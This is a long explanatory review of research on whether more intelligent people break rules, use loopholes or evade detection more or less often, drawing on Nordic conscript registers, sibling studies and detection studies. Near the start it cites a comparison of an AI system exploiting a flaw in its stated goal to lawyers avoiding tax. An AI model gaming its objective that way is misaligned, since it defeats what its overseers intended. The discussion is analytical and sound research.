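# Intelligence and Rule Circumvention in Humans, and What the Evidence Implies About AI

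## What counts as circumventing a rule, and what intelligence tests measure

Criminologists and psychologists have studied since the early twentieth century whether more intelligent people break rules more or less often than others. One common intuition is that clever people find ways round rules because they are better at spotting gaps in the tax code, knowing which forms nobody checks, and arguing afterwards that a rule didn't apply to them. Another is that they have less need to, because they can get what they want by ordinary means and can foresee the consequences of a breach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell combined versions of both ideas in a sentence from his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in the Overcoming Bias review *Russell's Human Compatible*. He wrote that people mostly leave loopholes alone, either because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because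 they lack the ingenuity to find the gaps. Greater intelligence would presumably increase both understanding and ingenuity, so Russell's sentence doesn't predict whether clever people exploit loopholes more or less often.

People who argue about artificial intelligence cite human behavior because humans are the only highly capable agents with a long record of dealing with rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, compares an AI system that exploits a flaw in its stated goal to a corporation whose lawyers find legal ways to avoid tax.

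### What an intelligence test measures

An intelligence test consists of many short mental tasks, such as defining words, doing mental arithmetic and completing visual puzzles. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarize it with a single general factor, *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on any given test. Intelligence, or cognitive ability, means this factor, which organizational psychologists call general mental ability (GMA).

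Test makers usually report the overall score as an IQ, scaled to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. Some tests also give separate verbal and performance IQs. According to Bradley Wright's encyclopedia entry *Intelligence and Crime*, verbal IQ comes from tests of knowledge, vocabulary, abstract reasoning and mental arithmetic, and performance IQ comes from nonverbal tests such as visual puzzles.

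Such a battery does not measure whether a person tells the truth, can resist temptation or cares who gets hurt. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, note that critics often fault the tests for omitting motivation, empathy and morality. They argue that the tests also omit rational thinking, which means choosing actions that serve one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. They report that performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks correlates with intelligence at only about .20 to .35. Values, self-control and honesty are therefore separate traits, and any link between them and IQ has to be established by research.

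Intelligence test scores reflect more than intelligence. People who do not try will score lower than they could, especially when the result does not matter to them. Many studies also use school achievement tests or grades in place of an IQ test, and these reflect personality as well as ability. When grades predict good conduct, persistence may be part of the reason.

Research on cheating and bias also often uses Raven's Progressive Matrices and numeracy scales. Each Raven's puzzle shows an array of figures with one missing, and the person picks the image that completes the pattern. *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India* describes the matrices as a measure of fluid intelligence, meaning reasoning that does not draw on schooling or language. A Raven's score is thus a fair stand-in for intelligence, though the test uses only one kind of puzzle.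 Numeracy scales test how well people handle numbers and probabilities, and scores on them also correlate strongly with intelligence.

The cognitive reflection test is harder to classify. Its items have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), 67 percent of the people tested said that the hammer costs $30, and 26 percent gave the right answer, $15. Shane Frederick, who introduced the test in 2005, conjectured that it identifies people who stop and check. Others think it is a mathematics test with tricks in it. Meyer and colleagues disagreed among themselves about this, so they ran a joint study of 4,407 people to settle it. Scores correlated at .75 with an ordinary mathematics test, yet the reflection test better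 predicted people's beliefs and their choices about delay and risk. *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2022) pooled earlier studies and reached the opposite conclusion. Intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69 percent of the variation in scores, and there was no evidence of a separate reflection factor.

Both results are compatible with the test measuring mostly ability and, to a smaller degree, a habit of checking one's first answer. That habit is distinct from conscientiousness. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* found no correlation between reflection scores and questionnaire measures of diligence, perfectionism or prudence.

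### Four kinds of conduct

Rule circumvention means defeating a rule's purpose, and it covers several kinds of conduct that researchers study with different methods. *Rule-breaking* is doing what the words of a rule forbid, or not doing what they require. *Loophole use* is following some reading of a rule's words while knowingly defeating its purpose. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) gives the example of a child who heaps the toys on the bed after their mother says she does not want to see anything on the floor. *Concealment* is hiding a breach so that nobody detects it or traces it to the person responsible. *Motivated rationalization* is reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants, such as that a rule does not apply to oneself. It can accompany any of the other three, or lead to no action at all.

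The line between breaking a rule and using a loophole depends on what one takes a rule to be, and legal philosophers disagree about that. Followers of H. L. A. Hart hold that the text is at least sometimes enough to decide whether a rule covers a case, while followers of Lon Fuller hold that nobody can understand a rule without its purpose (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020, *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*). A strict follower of Fuller might say that the child with the toys on the bed has simply disobeyed. Lay people lean somewhat towards this view. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that they blame a person who violates the perceived intention of a law, even if that person has kept to its literal meaning.

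The legal scholar Leo Katz doubts that a gap between letter and spirit explains loopholes. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Katz points out that people who want to deceive would rather mislead than lie, even where no law applies and so clumsy drafting cannot have left a gap. One can answer that they are following the words of a moral rule, "say nothing false", while defeating its purpose. But the example shows that people use loopholes to spare their conscience as well as to escape punishment.

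Some cases that look alike belong in different categories. A driver who misses a sign and does 40 in a 30 zone has broken the rule, since the limit applies even to drivers who did not see it. But the driver did not decide to break it and has hidden nothing. If intelligence affects this kind of breach, it does so through attention or knowledge of the road. A study that counts speeding fines will group this driver with one who speeds on purpose and watches for cameras.

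A conscientious objector who openly refuses to serve in the army breaks the rule deliberately but conceals nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* distinguishes this from conscientious evasion, in which a draftee with the same convictions avoids service covertly. Where the law exempts objectors, they break no rule. Rationalization is an unlikely explanation for a belief so inconvenient that it may send its holder to prison.

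An employee who works to rule follows every line of the manual, even when this slows production to a crawl. This is compliance if the employee is only declining to do unpaid extras, but it is loophole use if the employee knows the manual is meant to keep work moving and uses it to slow the work down. Bridgers and colleagues note that workers and soldiers have long used deliberate misunderstanding in this way when they were unwilling to obey but afraid to refuse.

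The taxpayer with a legal shelter could be engaged in tax planning, avoidance or evasion. HMRC's *Tackling tax avoidance* (2012), a briefing from the British tax authority, counts saving in a tax-exempt account as tax planning, because Parliament meant people to use the relief. Avoidance is bending the rules for an advantage that Parliament never intended, often through artificial transactions with no other purpose, and that is loophole use. A scheme that relies on concealment or false information is evasion, which is rule-breaking with concealment added. Tax Policy Associates describe a taxpayer who carefully and sincerely believes in a clever legal way not to pay, but whom the courts find to be wrong. That person never complied with the law, and owes the tax with interest but no penalty. According to the government's current guidance, *Introduction to tax avoidance*, most avoidance schemes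 do not work. Many people who thought they had found a loophole had therefore broken a rule.

Suppose a manager signs a form on Monday, dates it the previous Friday and believes that this does no harm. If the rules require the true date, the manager has broken them, and the false date also conceals the delay. The manager's belief may be correct, an honest mistake, or a conclusion reached because it was convenient. Only the last is motivated rationalization, and nobody can tell from the form which it is. The legal scholars Feldman and Smith challenge the assumption that only bad people try to circumvent the law, and people like this manager are a reason to doubt it.

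### From opportunity to record

Before a breach appears in a police file or a personnel record, a person must have an opportunity, decide to try, succeed, and then fail to escape detection. (Failed attempts sometimes reach the record too, but leaving them out keeps the arithmetic simple.) The share of people with a recorded breach is the product of the four probabilities:

P(record) = P(opportunity) × P(try, given opportunity) × P(success, given a try) × P(detection, given success)

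Intelligence could plausibly affect every one of these, and not all in the same direction. Wright suggests that more intelligent people may have more opportunities for white-collar crime and may feel more confident of getting away with an offence. But they may also have more to lose. They may also be better at hiding their offences. The differential detection hypothesis holds that more intelligent offenders get caught less often, so records understate their offending. The following example uses invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people to show how the chain might work.

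| Step | Average scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Have an opportunity | 200 | 400 |
| Decide to try | 40 (20% of those with an opportunity) | 40 (10%) |
| Succeed | 20 (50% of those who try) | 32 (80%) |
| Enter the record | 10 (50% of those who succeed) | 8 (25%) |

Official records would show high scorers offending less, with 8 recorded breaches to low scorers' 10. A complete count of successful breaches would show high scorers committing 60 percent more. A survey of attempts would find no difference, and an experiment that gave everybody the same opportunity would find high scorers half as willing to take it. Each result would be correct for what it measured. A single correlation between IQ and recorded breaches cannot show which of these situations produced it.

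The same chain separates capability from propensity, a distinction also used in research on testing AI systems. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish what a subject can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it tried, whether or not it chooses to try. Success and avoiding detection depend on capability, the decision to try depends on propensity, and opportunity depends largely on circumstances.

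Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show that the two even call for different mathematics. The usual model of capability gives the chance of success on a task as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the transition. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always raises it. For a propensity there can be too little and too much, so they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, which leaves a band in between where the subject does well. Their illustration is a choice between a sure $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless chooser misses it and so does a timid one, and neither need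 be bad at arithmetic. In their tests on language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. An IQ score is an estimate of capability, and gives no direct information about where a person stands on a propensity such as willingness to cheat.

### How to read the numbers

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. Wright gives about −.20 as the typical figure for IQ and criminal behaviour. Squaring that gives .04, which means that differences in IQ account for 4 percent of the variation in offending. The same correlation looks larger when expressed as offending rates. If half of a population offends and everyone is divided into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, a correlation of −.20 corresponds to offending by 40 percent of the higher half and 60 percent of the lower. For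 comparison, Wright cites correlations of .40 between crime and having delinquent friends and −.13 between crime and full-time employment. None of these correlations establishes causation.

The gap between two groups' average scores can be measured in standard deviations. If offenders average 92.5 on an IQ test and non-offenders average 100, the gap is 7.5 points, or half a standard deviation. The groups would still overlap considerably, with about 31 percent of offenders scoring above the average non-offender if both groups' scores are bell-shaped and equally spread.

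An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, where the odds are the number of people who have the outcome divided by the number who do not. If 20 of 100 low scorers offend, their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 high scorers offend, their odds are 10/90, or about 0.11. The odds ratio is 2.25, although low scorers are only twice as likely to offend. This difference grows as the outcome becomes more common. If 60 percent of low scorers and 40 percent of high scorers offend, the odds ratio is still 2.25, but low scorers are only 1.5 times as likely to offend. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means the group named first has the lower odds. To interpret an odds ratio, a reader therefore needs to know which group is named first and how common the outcome was.

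All of these figures depend on who was in the sample. Range restriction is the distortion of a correlation when a sample covers only part of the range of a trait. Suppose IQ and some form of misconduct correlate at −.20 in the whole population, and a firm hires only from a band of applicants whose IQ scores have a standard deviation of 7.5 instead of 15. If the relation is the same straight line throughout, the correlation among the firm's staff will be about −.10. Researchers can correct for this when they know both standard deviations, but the correction assumes the relation has the same shape outside the band as inside it. The problem is worst in studies of employees, whom firms have already selected, and in laboratory experiments on university students, which seldom include anyone with a below-average IQ.

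## Intelligence and criminal offending

Researchers have studied the relationship between intelligence and crime for longer than they have studied intelligence and any other form of rule-breaking. Early in the twentieth century, many thought most offenders were "feebleminded", the term then used for people with intellectual disabilities. According to *Intelligence and Crime*, fifty studies from 1910 to 1914 put an average of 51 percent of institutionalized delinquents in this category. In 1931 the criminologist E. H. Sutherland compared adult offenders with army draftees, who were representative of the general population, and found nearly identical scores. Most criminologists then dropped the subject until 1977, when Travis Hirschi and Michael Hindelang reviewed half a dozen well-known studies and found that IQ predicted delinquency at least as strongly as race or social class did. In 1994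 Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray made much larger claims in *The Bell Curve*, including that racial differences in intelligence explain racial differences in crime rates. The hostile reaction to the book may have put researchers off the subject again.

### How large the difference is

Offenders score 8 to 10 IQ points below other people on average. The best evidence now comes from Finland, Norway and Sweden, where nearly every young man used to take an intelligence test when he reported for military service. Researchers can link the results to police and court records for whole birth cohorts. These studies leave out women, but they cover almost the full range of ability and don't depend on people's willingness to answer a survey.

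*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz et al., 2015) compared Finnish men's verbal, mathematical and spatial scores, and a composite of the three, with nine measures of offending from official records. The men were all born in 1987. Offending fell as scores rose, mostly in a straight line, with some curvature at the very lowest and very highest scores. According to the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the study included more than 20,000 men and covered offences from ages 15 to 21. He writes that men with the lowest scores often offended slightly less than those just above them, and that the decline levelled off or slightly reversed at the top. The near-straight line counts against the early theory that offending clusters among people with very low scores and differs little among everyone else. But records that stop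 at 21 can't show much about the crimes people commit in the course of a career.

*Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) followed everybody born in Norway from 1977 to 1981 and recorded when, if ever, each person was first charged with a crime after turning 15. Between 22 and 25 percent of the men, depending on their year of birth, had been charged by the age of 23. The hazard rate, which is the chance that somebody not yet charged will receive a first charge in the next short interval, rose steeply after 15 and peaked between 16½ and 20. At the peak, the rate for men with the lowest intelligence scores was 6 to 17 times the rate for men with the highest, depending on the type of offence. The difference was largest for theft and violence and smallest for alcohol and drug offences.

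Galloway and Pudney left out economic offences, which include some white-collar crime, because there were too few to analyse. Intelligence seems most likely to be an advantage in these offences. Without them, the Norwegian figures mainly cover theft, violence, vandalism and drug offences among young men.

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the Swedish army's intelligence test scores for 700,514 men born from 1961 to 1975 to their convictions for violent crime up to 2009. The scores are on a nine-point scale with a mean of 5, and one point equals 7.5 IQ points. Among the men with a brother or half-brother in the data, those with a violent conviction averaged 3.8 and those without averaged 5.2, a gap of about ten IQ points.

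Intelligence is less strongly linked to minor offences than to serious ones. *Intelligence and Crime* summarizes a study by Scott Menard and Barbara Morse of 257 high-school students in San Diego. IQ correlated at −.16 with serious delinquency such as robbery and car theft, and at −.08 with offences such as petty theft, truancy and vandalism. The students reported their own behaviour, so the results aren't strictly comparable with the conscript studies, but the Norwegian results for alcohol and drugs fit the same pattern.

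Intelligence may also protect against offending more in people who are at high risk of it for other reasons than in people at low risk. A meta-analysis found fifteen studies that followed people over time to test whether above-average intelligence protects against offending, and some of them compared these two groups. The pooled odds ratio was 2.32 in the high-risk groups (95 percent confidence interval 1.49 to 3.63) and 1.33 in the low-risk groups (0.88 to 2.01). The second interval includes 1, so intelligence may have made no difference among low-risk people.

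Both ratios compare more intelligent with less intelligent people within the same risk group. Among high-risk people, the odds of staying out of crime were 2.32 times as high for the more intelligent, so the odds of offending were 2.32 times as high for the less intelligent. If, hypothetically, 40 percent of the less intelligent people in a high-risk group offend, their odds of offending are 40/60, or 0.67. Dividing by 2.32 gives odds of 0.29 for the more intelligent, which means about 22 percent of them would offend. If 10 percent of the less intelligent people in a low-risk group offend, a ratio of 1.33 implies that just under 8 percent of the more intelligent would.

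Later Swedish work casts some doubt on the contrast. Researchers followed 495,109 conscripts who had at least one parent with a criminal conviction, a strong risk factor for offending. Men who scored 7 to 9 had 0.18 to 0.40 times the hazard of conviction of men who scored 1 to 3, depending on whether the researchers counted violent, non-violent or all offences. The researchers found the same pattern in 847,677 men whose parents had no convictions, and concluded that ability protects people in general, not specifically those at high risk. However, a parent's conviction is only one kind of risk, and the studies in the meta-analysis may have selected people at greater risk.

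### The case that the effect is small or due to social class

Herrnstein and Murray thought IQ affected crime and other social problems strongly enough that policy should shift its focus from poverty and unemployment to "coping with cognitive disadvantage". In *Crime and the Bell Curve*, Cullen, Gendreau and colleagues (1997) reanalysed Herrnstein and Murray's crime data and found that the effect was at most modest. They also summarized earlier meta-analyses and found that a range of other factors, many of them changeable, predicted crime much better than IQ. Menard and Morse called the association between IQ and crime negligible, but Stewart-Williams ranks intelligence far above poverty, peers and personality.

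Much of this dispute is about how to express the same numbers. Among the full brothers in the Swedish data, men with a violent conviction scored 0.72 standard deviations below the others. Because only 6.6 percent of these men had a violent conviction, that gap corresponds to a correlation of about −.18, close to the −.20 that critics dismiss as explaining 4 percent of the variation. Low scorers are heavily over-represented among violent offenders, but the great majority of them never get a violent conviction, so a low score is a poor guide to what a particular man will do. Cullen and colleagues accepted that IQ contributes to crime and that theories of crime have to include it. They objected to the weight that *The Bell Curve* put on it and to the punitive policies the book defended.

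Social class is a more serious objection. Children from poor homes score lower on average and offend more, and poverty might cause both. Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, addressed this with propensity score methods, which compare people with different IQs but otherwise similar backgrounds. In data from the American National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, they found less offending at both low and high IQs than in the middle. They also warned that the distribution of social class may prevent any statistical method from giving an unbiased estimate. Matching needs people from similar homes with very different IQs, and there are hardly any to compare if few children of rich parents score low and few children of poor parents score high.

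The Finnish results, which show bends only at the extremes, probably deserve more weight on the shape of the relation because they cover nearly all the men born in one year. The Nordic registers also give some reason to doubt that social class explains the gap. Frisell and colleagues adjusted for household income, single motherhood and the size of the home town, and their estimate hardly changed. Galloway and Pudney had richer information, including both parents' education, their employment in each year of the child's life, and any divorce or death in the family. Some of these factors made a large difference to offending. Children of highly educated fathers had a 25 to almost 60 percent lower risk of a first charge, depending on the offence, than children of fathers with little education. Yet adding all these factors to the model reduced the ability gradient only slightly.

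A Finnish study of more than 650,000 people, *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, compared siblings to test the effect of income itself. It found no causal link between childhood family income and later arrests for violent crime. If that is right, income can't explain the association between ability and violence. But class involves more than income, and poverty may do damage in the United States that it doesn't do in Finland.

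Two other objections concern the tests. The lack of effort that lowers some people's scores might also go with offending. Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2015), in *Paternal antisocial behavior and sons' cognitive ability*, cite evidence that motivation inflates the link but does not account for all of it. They add that the army's test had real consequences for the men who took it, which should have made them try harder. (A conscript who hoped to escape service might have done the opposite.)

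Crime might also lower intelligence, through head injuries, drug use or leaving school early. This is a real possibility in the conscript studies, because the men took the test at about 18, when some had already been offending for years. But in a small Swedish study that followed 122 males from early childhood, IQ at age three correlated at about −.25 with registered crime up to age 30. And in the study of the sons of convicted parents, the results were much the same when the analysis included only men whose first conviction came after the test.

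### Brothers, cousins and the question of cause

Statistical controls account only for factors that have been measured. Comparing brothers who grew up together also accounts for what they share, measured or not, including their parents, their home and usually their neighbourhood and school. If the lower-scoring brother is still more likely to offend, the factors they fully share cannot explain the difference.

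Before 2012 there were only two such comparisons. One, from 1936, set 105 delinquents against their non-delinquent siblings, and the other used 411 thirteen-year-old twins in London. Neither found a significant link within families, but both were too small to rule one out. Frisell and colleagues had 119,195 pairs of full brothers, along with thousands of pairs of half-brothers. They used a probit model, which gives the chance of a violent conviction as

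P = Φ(a + b × score)

where Φ is the function that converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, and b is the effect of one more point on the nine-point scale. A more negative b means a steeper fall in convictions as scores rise.

| Type of brothers | b, all men compared | b, within pairs | b expected within pairs without confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.17 |
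| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.17 |

If 5 percent of men with average scores were convicted of a violent crime, a b of −0.19 would mean conviction rates of about 10 percent for men with an IQ of 85 and 2 percent for men with an IQ of 115. A b of −0.10 would mean rates of about 7 percent and 3 percent.

The table includes the last column because errors in the test matter more when researchers compare brothers. Full brothers tend to have similar ability (their scores correlated at .49), so the true difference between them is often small, but each score still contains just as much random error. Comparing brothers would therefore show a weaker link between ability and violence even if family background had no influence. Frisell and colleagues calculated how much weaker, assuming that the test's reliability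 was between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is a test without error. Error could explain the whole drop for half-brothers raised apart, but it could do so for full brothers only if the reliability was below 0.7, which is implausibly low for a test of this kind. They concluded that something brothers share when they grow up together, possibly the way their parents raised them, explains part of the link, but by their figures some 60 to 70 percent of it remains.

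Something other than intelligence may explain some or all of that remainder. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and traits such as impulsivity are about as heritable as intelligence. A boy who inherits lower ability than his brother may also inherit a shorter temper, and comparing the brothers cannot separate the effects of the two traits. When brothers' scores differ widely, the cause may be something unusual, such as a head injury that lowered one boy's score and made him more aggressive. This would make the link within pairs look stronger than the true effect of intelligence. Some of the remainder may also reflect who gets caught, since the outcome is a conviction.

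In the study of men with convicted parents, the association between ability and convictions also weakened somewhat but persisted when full brothers were compared. An army psychologist had interviewed each man and rated his psychological functioning, which covered stress resilience, emotional stability, persistence, independence and focus on the group. Men with the best ratings had 0.25 to 0.44 times the hazard of conviction of those with the worst, nearly as large a difference as the one for ability. The two measures correlated at .39, and the analysis of ability did not hold psychological functioning constant, so some of the apparent effect of intelligence may be due to a steadier character.

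Latvala and colleagues mainly tested whether a father's crimes lower his son's intelligence, though their study is often cited in this debate. Across 1,177,173 Swedish men, those whose fathers had any criminal conviction scored 0.53 points lower on the nine-point scale. Among cousins where only one of the two fathers had a conviction, the gap was 0.38 when the fathers were half-brothers and 0.22 when they were full brothers. It disappeared when the fathers were identical twins, with an estimate of 0.14 in the opposite direction and a margin of error that included zero. Because the gap was smaller when the fathers shared more genes, the researchers attributed most of the overall gap to genes and very little to life with a criminal father.

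As a check, the researchers tested the reverse relationship, between the father's ability and the son's convictions. Each additional point in the father's score was associated with 13 percent lower odds that the son had a conviction. This link was also weaker among more closely related fathers, at 7 percent for full brothers. For identical twins, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

Even if these results mean that the link between intelligence and crime is genetic, it could still be causal. Suppose that being intelligent does make a man less likely to offend. An intelligent father will tend to pass on genes for high ability, so his sons will tend to score higher and offend less. His identical twin has the same genes to pass on, so the twin's sons will also tend to offend less, even if the twin scored lower on the day of the test. Comparing these cousins would then show no link between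 fathers' scores and sons' offending, even though intelligence was affecting behaviour. Neither analysis compares a man's own score with his own record. Latvala and colleagues do show that genes play a part in both traits, which makes it more important to find out whether the differences that remain between brothers are genetic too. A large study of identical twins who differ in their own ability would come closer to an answer.

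### Why more intelligent people might offend less

The most widely supported explanation among criminologists is that low ability leads to delinquency through school failure. Children with lower ability get worse marks, become frustrated and lose their attachment to school, and then have less to hold them back from delinquency. The usual evidence is that the link between IQ and delinquency shrinks when researchers hold school performance constant. Frisell and colleagues warn against relying on this. The method only works if the whole association between school performance and delinquency is causal, and it probably isn't, since a boy who is already getting into fights may do badly at school because of it. As they also point out, low scores go together with conduct problems before children start school, so school failure can't be the original cause of these problems, though it may well make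 them worse.

A related theory is that young children who have trouble with language may learn less about how to behave, because parents teach this largely by talking to them. *Intelligence and Crime* reports supporting evidence from a study of 430 boys in Pittsburgh, in which delinquency correlated at −.33 with verbal IQ and only −.06 with performance IQ. But in the Finnish cohort the decline was similar for verbal, mathematical and spatial scores, so language is probably not the main reason for the difference there, though it may have played a larger role in Pittsburgh.

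Patience is another candidate. A crime usually pays at once, while the punishment comes later if it comes at all, so people who care little about the future have less reason to hold back. Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues (2014), in *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior*, tested this with a survey that nearly all thirteen-year-olds in the Stockholm area filled out at school in 1966. It asked them whether they would rather have 900 kronor now or 9,000 kronor in five years (in present-day money). Someone who finds the two equally attractive is discounting the future at a rate d such that

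900 × (1 + d)^5 = 9,000

which gives a d of about 58 percent a year. Even so, 13 percent of the children preferred the 900 kronor, and about half of these were certain about it.

Of the 6,749 boys in the analysis, 29 percent had a criminal conviction by the age of 31. Boys who were certain they would wait for the money were 9.3 percentage points less likely to have a conviction than those who were certain they would not, after controlling for spatial ability test scores and the parents' education and income. Most of the difference was between the boys who were certain they wanted the money now and all the others. The link between impatience and crime was stronger among boys of below-average ability. It shrank by about 40 percent when the researchers also controlled for years of schooling, so impatience may lead to crime partly by making boys more likely to drop out.

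Åkerlund and colleagues found that the link between patience and crime was about one third as large as the link between intelligence and crime. Each link was estimated with the other trait held constant, so the result does not mean that patience explains a third of the effect of intelligence. The boys' patience was also measured crudely, with a single hypothetical question, and a better measure might have predicted crime more strongly.

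Other evidence on patience is mixed. *Value preference in forensic population*, a systematic review of research on people who have committed offences, found two longitudinal studies. One followed 213 men on parole in the United States, all with substance use disorders, for a little over a year, and found that impatience did not predict new offences. The other tracked 411 males from age 18 to 56 and found that impatience did predict convictions. The parolees had all offended before, and patience may matter more for whether people start offending than for how often they offend afterwards. Åkerlund and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

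Self-control is a related but different trait, since a person can care about the future and still lose their temper. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2022), in *Preferences predict who commits crime among young men*, measured both in Denmark. They invited a random sample of 18- and 19-year-olds to an online experiment with real money at stake. Participants chose how much of a sum to take in eight weeks and how much to leave for another eight weeks with interest (patience), how much to bet on a lottery (risk tolerance), and how much to share with a stranger (altruism). They also rated their own self-control. The researchers linked the answers of 2,254 young men to records of their convictions for offences committed between the ages of 15 and 20, and to their grades at the end of compulsory schooling.

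The table gives the estimated percentage-point difference in the chance of a conviction between the men who ranked lowest on each measure and those who ranked highest. Each estimate controls for the other measures, altruism, and many characteristics of the men and their parents.

| Measure | Property offences | Violent, drug or sexual offences |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | +3.2 | +2.3 (not significant) |
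| Impatience | +2.2 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Self-control | −1.5 (not significant) | −6.5 |
| School grades | −5.1 | −5.7 |

Young men who stole tended to be willing to take risks and unwilling to wait, which fits the idea of theft as a calculated gamble. Those with convictions for violence, drugs or sexual offences tended to report poor self-control. School grades predicted both kinds of offence about equally well. They were the strongest predictor of offending overall, even after the researchers accounted for risk tolerance, patience and self-control. Most of the link between grades and crime therefore doesn't seem to be explained by those traits, at least as this study measured them.

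Grades are an imperfect stand-in for IQ, but Epper and colleagues got similar results when they used only mathematics grades, which may measure ability better. They also found that more altruistic men offended less, but this link disappeared once they took grades into account, because men with better grades had also been more generous in the experiment. The study does not show whether ability, upbringing or something else made these men more generous. Participants had fewer convictions than men who ignored the invitation, so the sample probably missed many of the most serious offenders.

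The last explanation is that intelligent people have more to lose. Galloway and Pudney worked this out in a model with two periods, adolescence and adulthood. A young person who commits a crime gains r, and with probability π gets caught and pays a penalty P. Time spent on crime also comes at the expense of education, and a criminal record does further damage to later earnings. Call a person's adult prospects W2 after a blameless youth, W1 after undetected crime and W0 after detected crime. If people value every krona equally (the full model is more general), then crime is worthwhile when

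r − πP − β(W2 − W1) − βπ(W1 − W0) > 0

where β is the weight a person gives to the future. Ability raises the return on education, so an able person usually has more to lose from both neglected schooling and a record.

Two hypothetical teenagers have the same chance to steal goods worth 10,000 kronor, with a 20 percent risk of being caught and a penalty of 5,000 if they are. Both care about the future as much as the present. For the less able one, neglected schooling would cost 4,000 in later earnings, and a criminal record would cost another 10,000 if he were caught. His expected gain from the theft is 10,000 − 1,000 − 4,000 − 2,000, or 3,000. For the abler one, those costs would be 10,000 and 30,000, so he could expect to lose 7,000 (10,000 − 1,000 − 10,000 − 6,000). The two are equally honest and equally good at reasoning, and they differ only in what they stand to earn legally. Patience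 also affects the result, through β, the weight given to the future. If the abler teenager gave the future only 30 percent of the weight he gave the present, the theft would be worthwhile for him too.

Galloway and Pudney used this model to show that a link between low ability and crime can arise without any defect in judgement or innate tendency to offend, but they did not test it against rival models. As they acknowledge, it fits theft much better than violence, although the ability gradient in Norway was steep for both. In the model, the good behaviour of able people depends on good prospects within the law and a real risk of getting caught. If ability also lowers that risk, the deterrent weakens, and the difference in offending could shrink or even reverse.

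## Whether clever offenders are merely harder to catch

The large studies of intelligence and crime count charges or convictions, so they miss anybody who offends and gets away with it. This biases the results if more intelligent people are caught less often for the same offences, as the differential detection hypothesis proposes. In the moderate version of the hypothesis, clever people do offend less, but records exaggerate the difference. In the strong version, they offend as much as other people or more, and the link between low IQ and crime appears only because the police mostly catch the less able.

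Researchers can test both versions by asking people what offenses they have committed. If the hypothesis is right, the link between IQ and offending should be weaker in these self-reports than in official records, and under the strong version it should disappear or reverse. Among people who admit to the same amount of offending, those with a police record should also have lower IQs than those without one.

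### What people admit and what the police know

Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested the hypothesis on 13-year-olds from a birth cohort in Dunedin, New Zealand. They compared children known to the police for delinquent acts, children who admitted equally frequent and serious delinquency but had no police record, and children with no history of delinquency. The two delinquent groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored significantly lower than the non-delinquent children. This is good evidence against the strong version, at least for young adolescents, because even the delinquents with no police record had lower IQs. It is weaker evidence against the moderate version because few children have a police record at 13, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the two delinquent groups. Children that age have also had little time to benefit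 from being careful.

Moffitt and Henry (1989), in *Neuropsychological assessment of executive functions in self-reported delinquents*, tested the mental abilities people use to plan ahead and hold back impulses. These abilities ought to be especially useful for avoiding detection. On five tests, adolescents known to the police did no worse than those who reported equivalent delinquency but had not been caught.

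Studies that follow people to later ages tend to find that ability does help offenders avoid arrest. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) compared people's criminal behaviour with their arrests, using the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent to Adult Health (Add Health), an American survey that has followed its participants from adolescence into adulthood. It found that people with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest. *The relationship between academic achievement and likelihood of police arrest among delinquents* (Yun, Cheong and Walsh, 2013) found that delinquents who did better at school were less likely to be arrested, even after allowing for low self-control.

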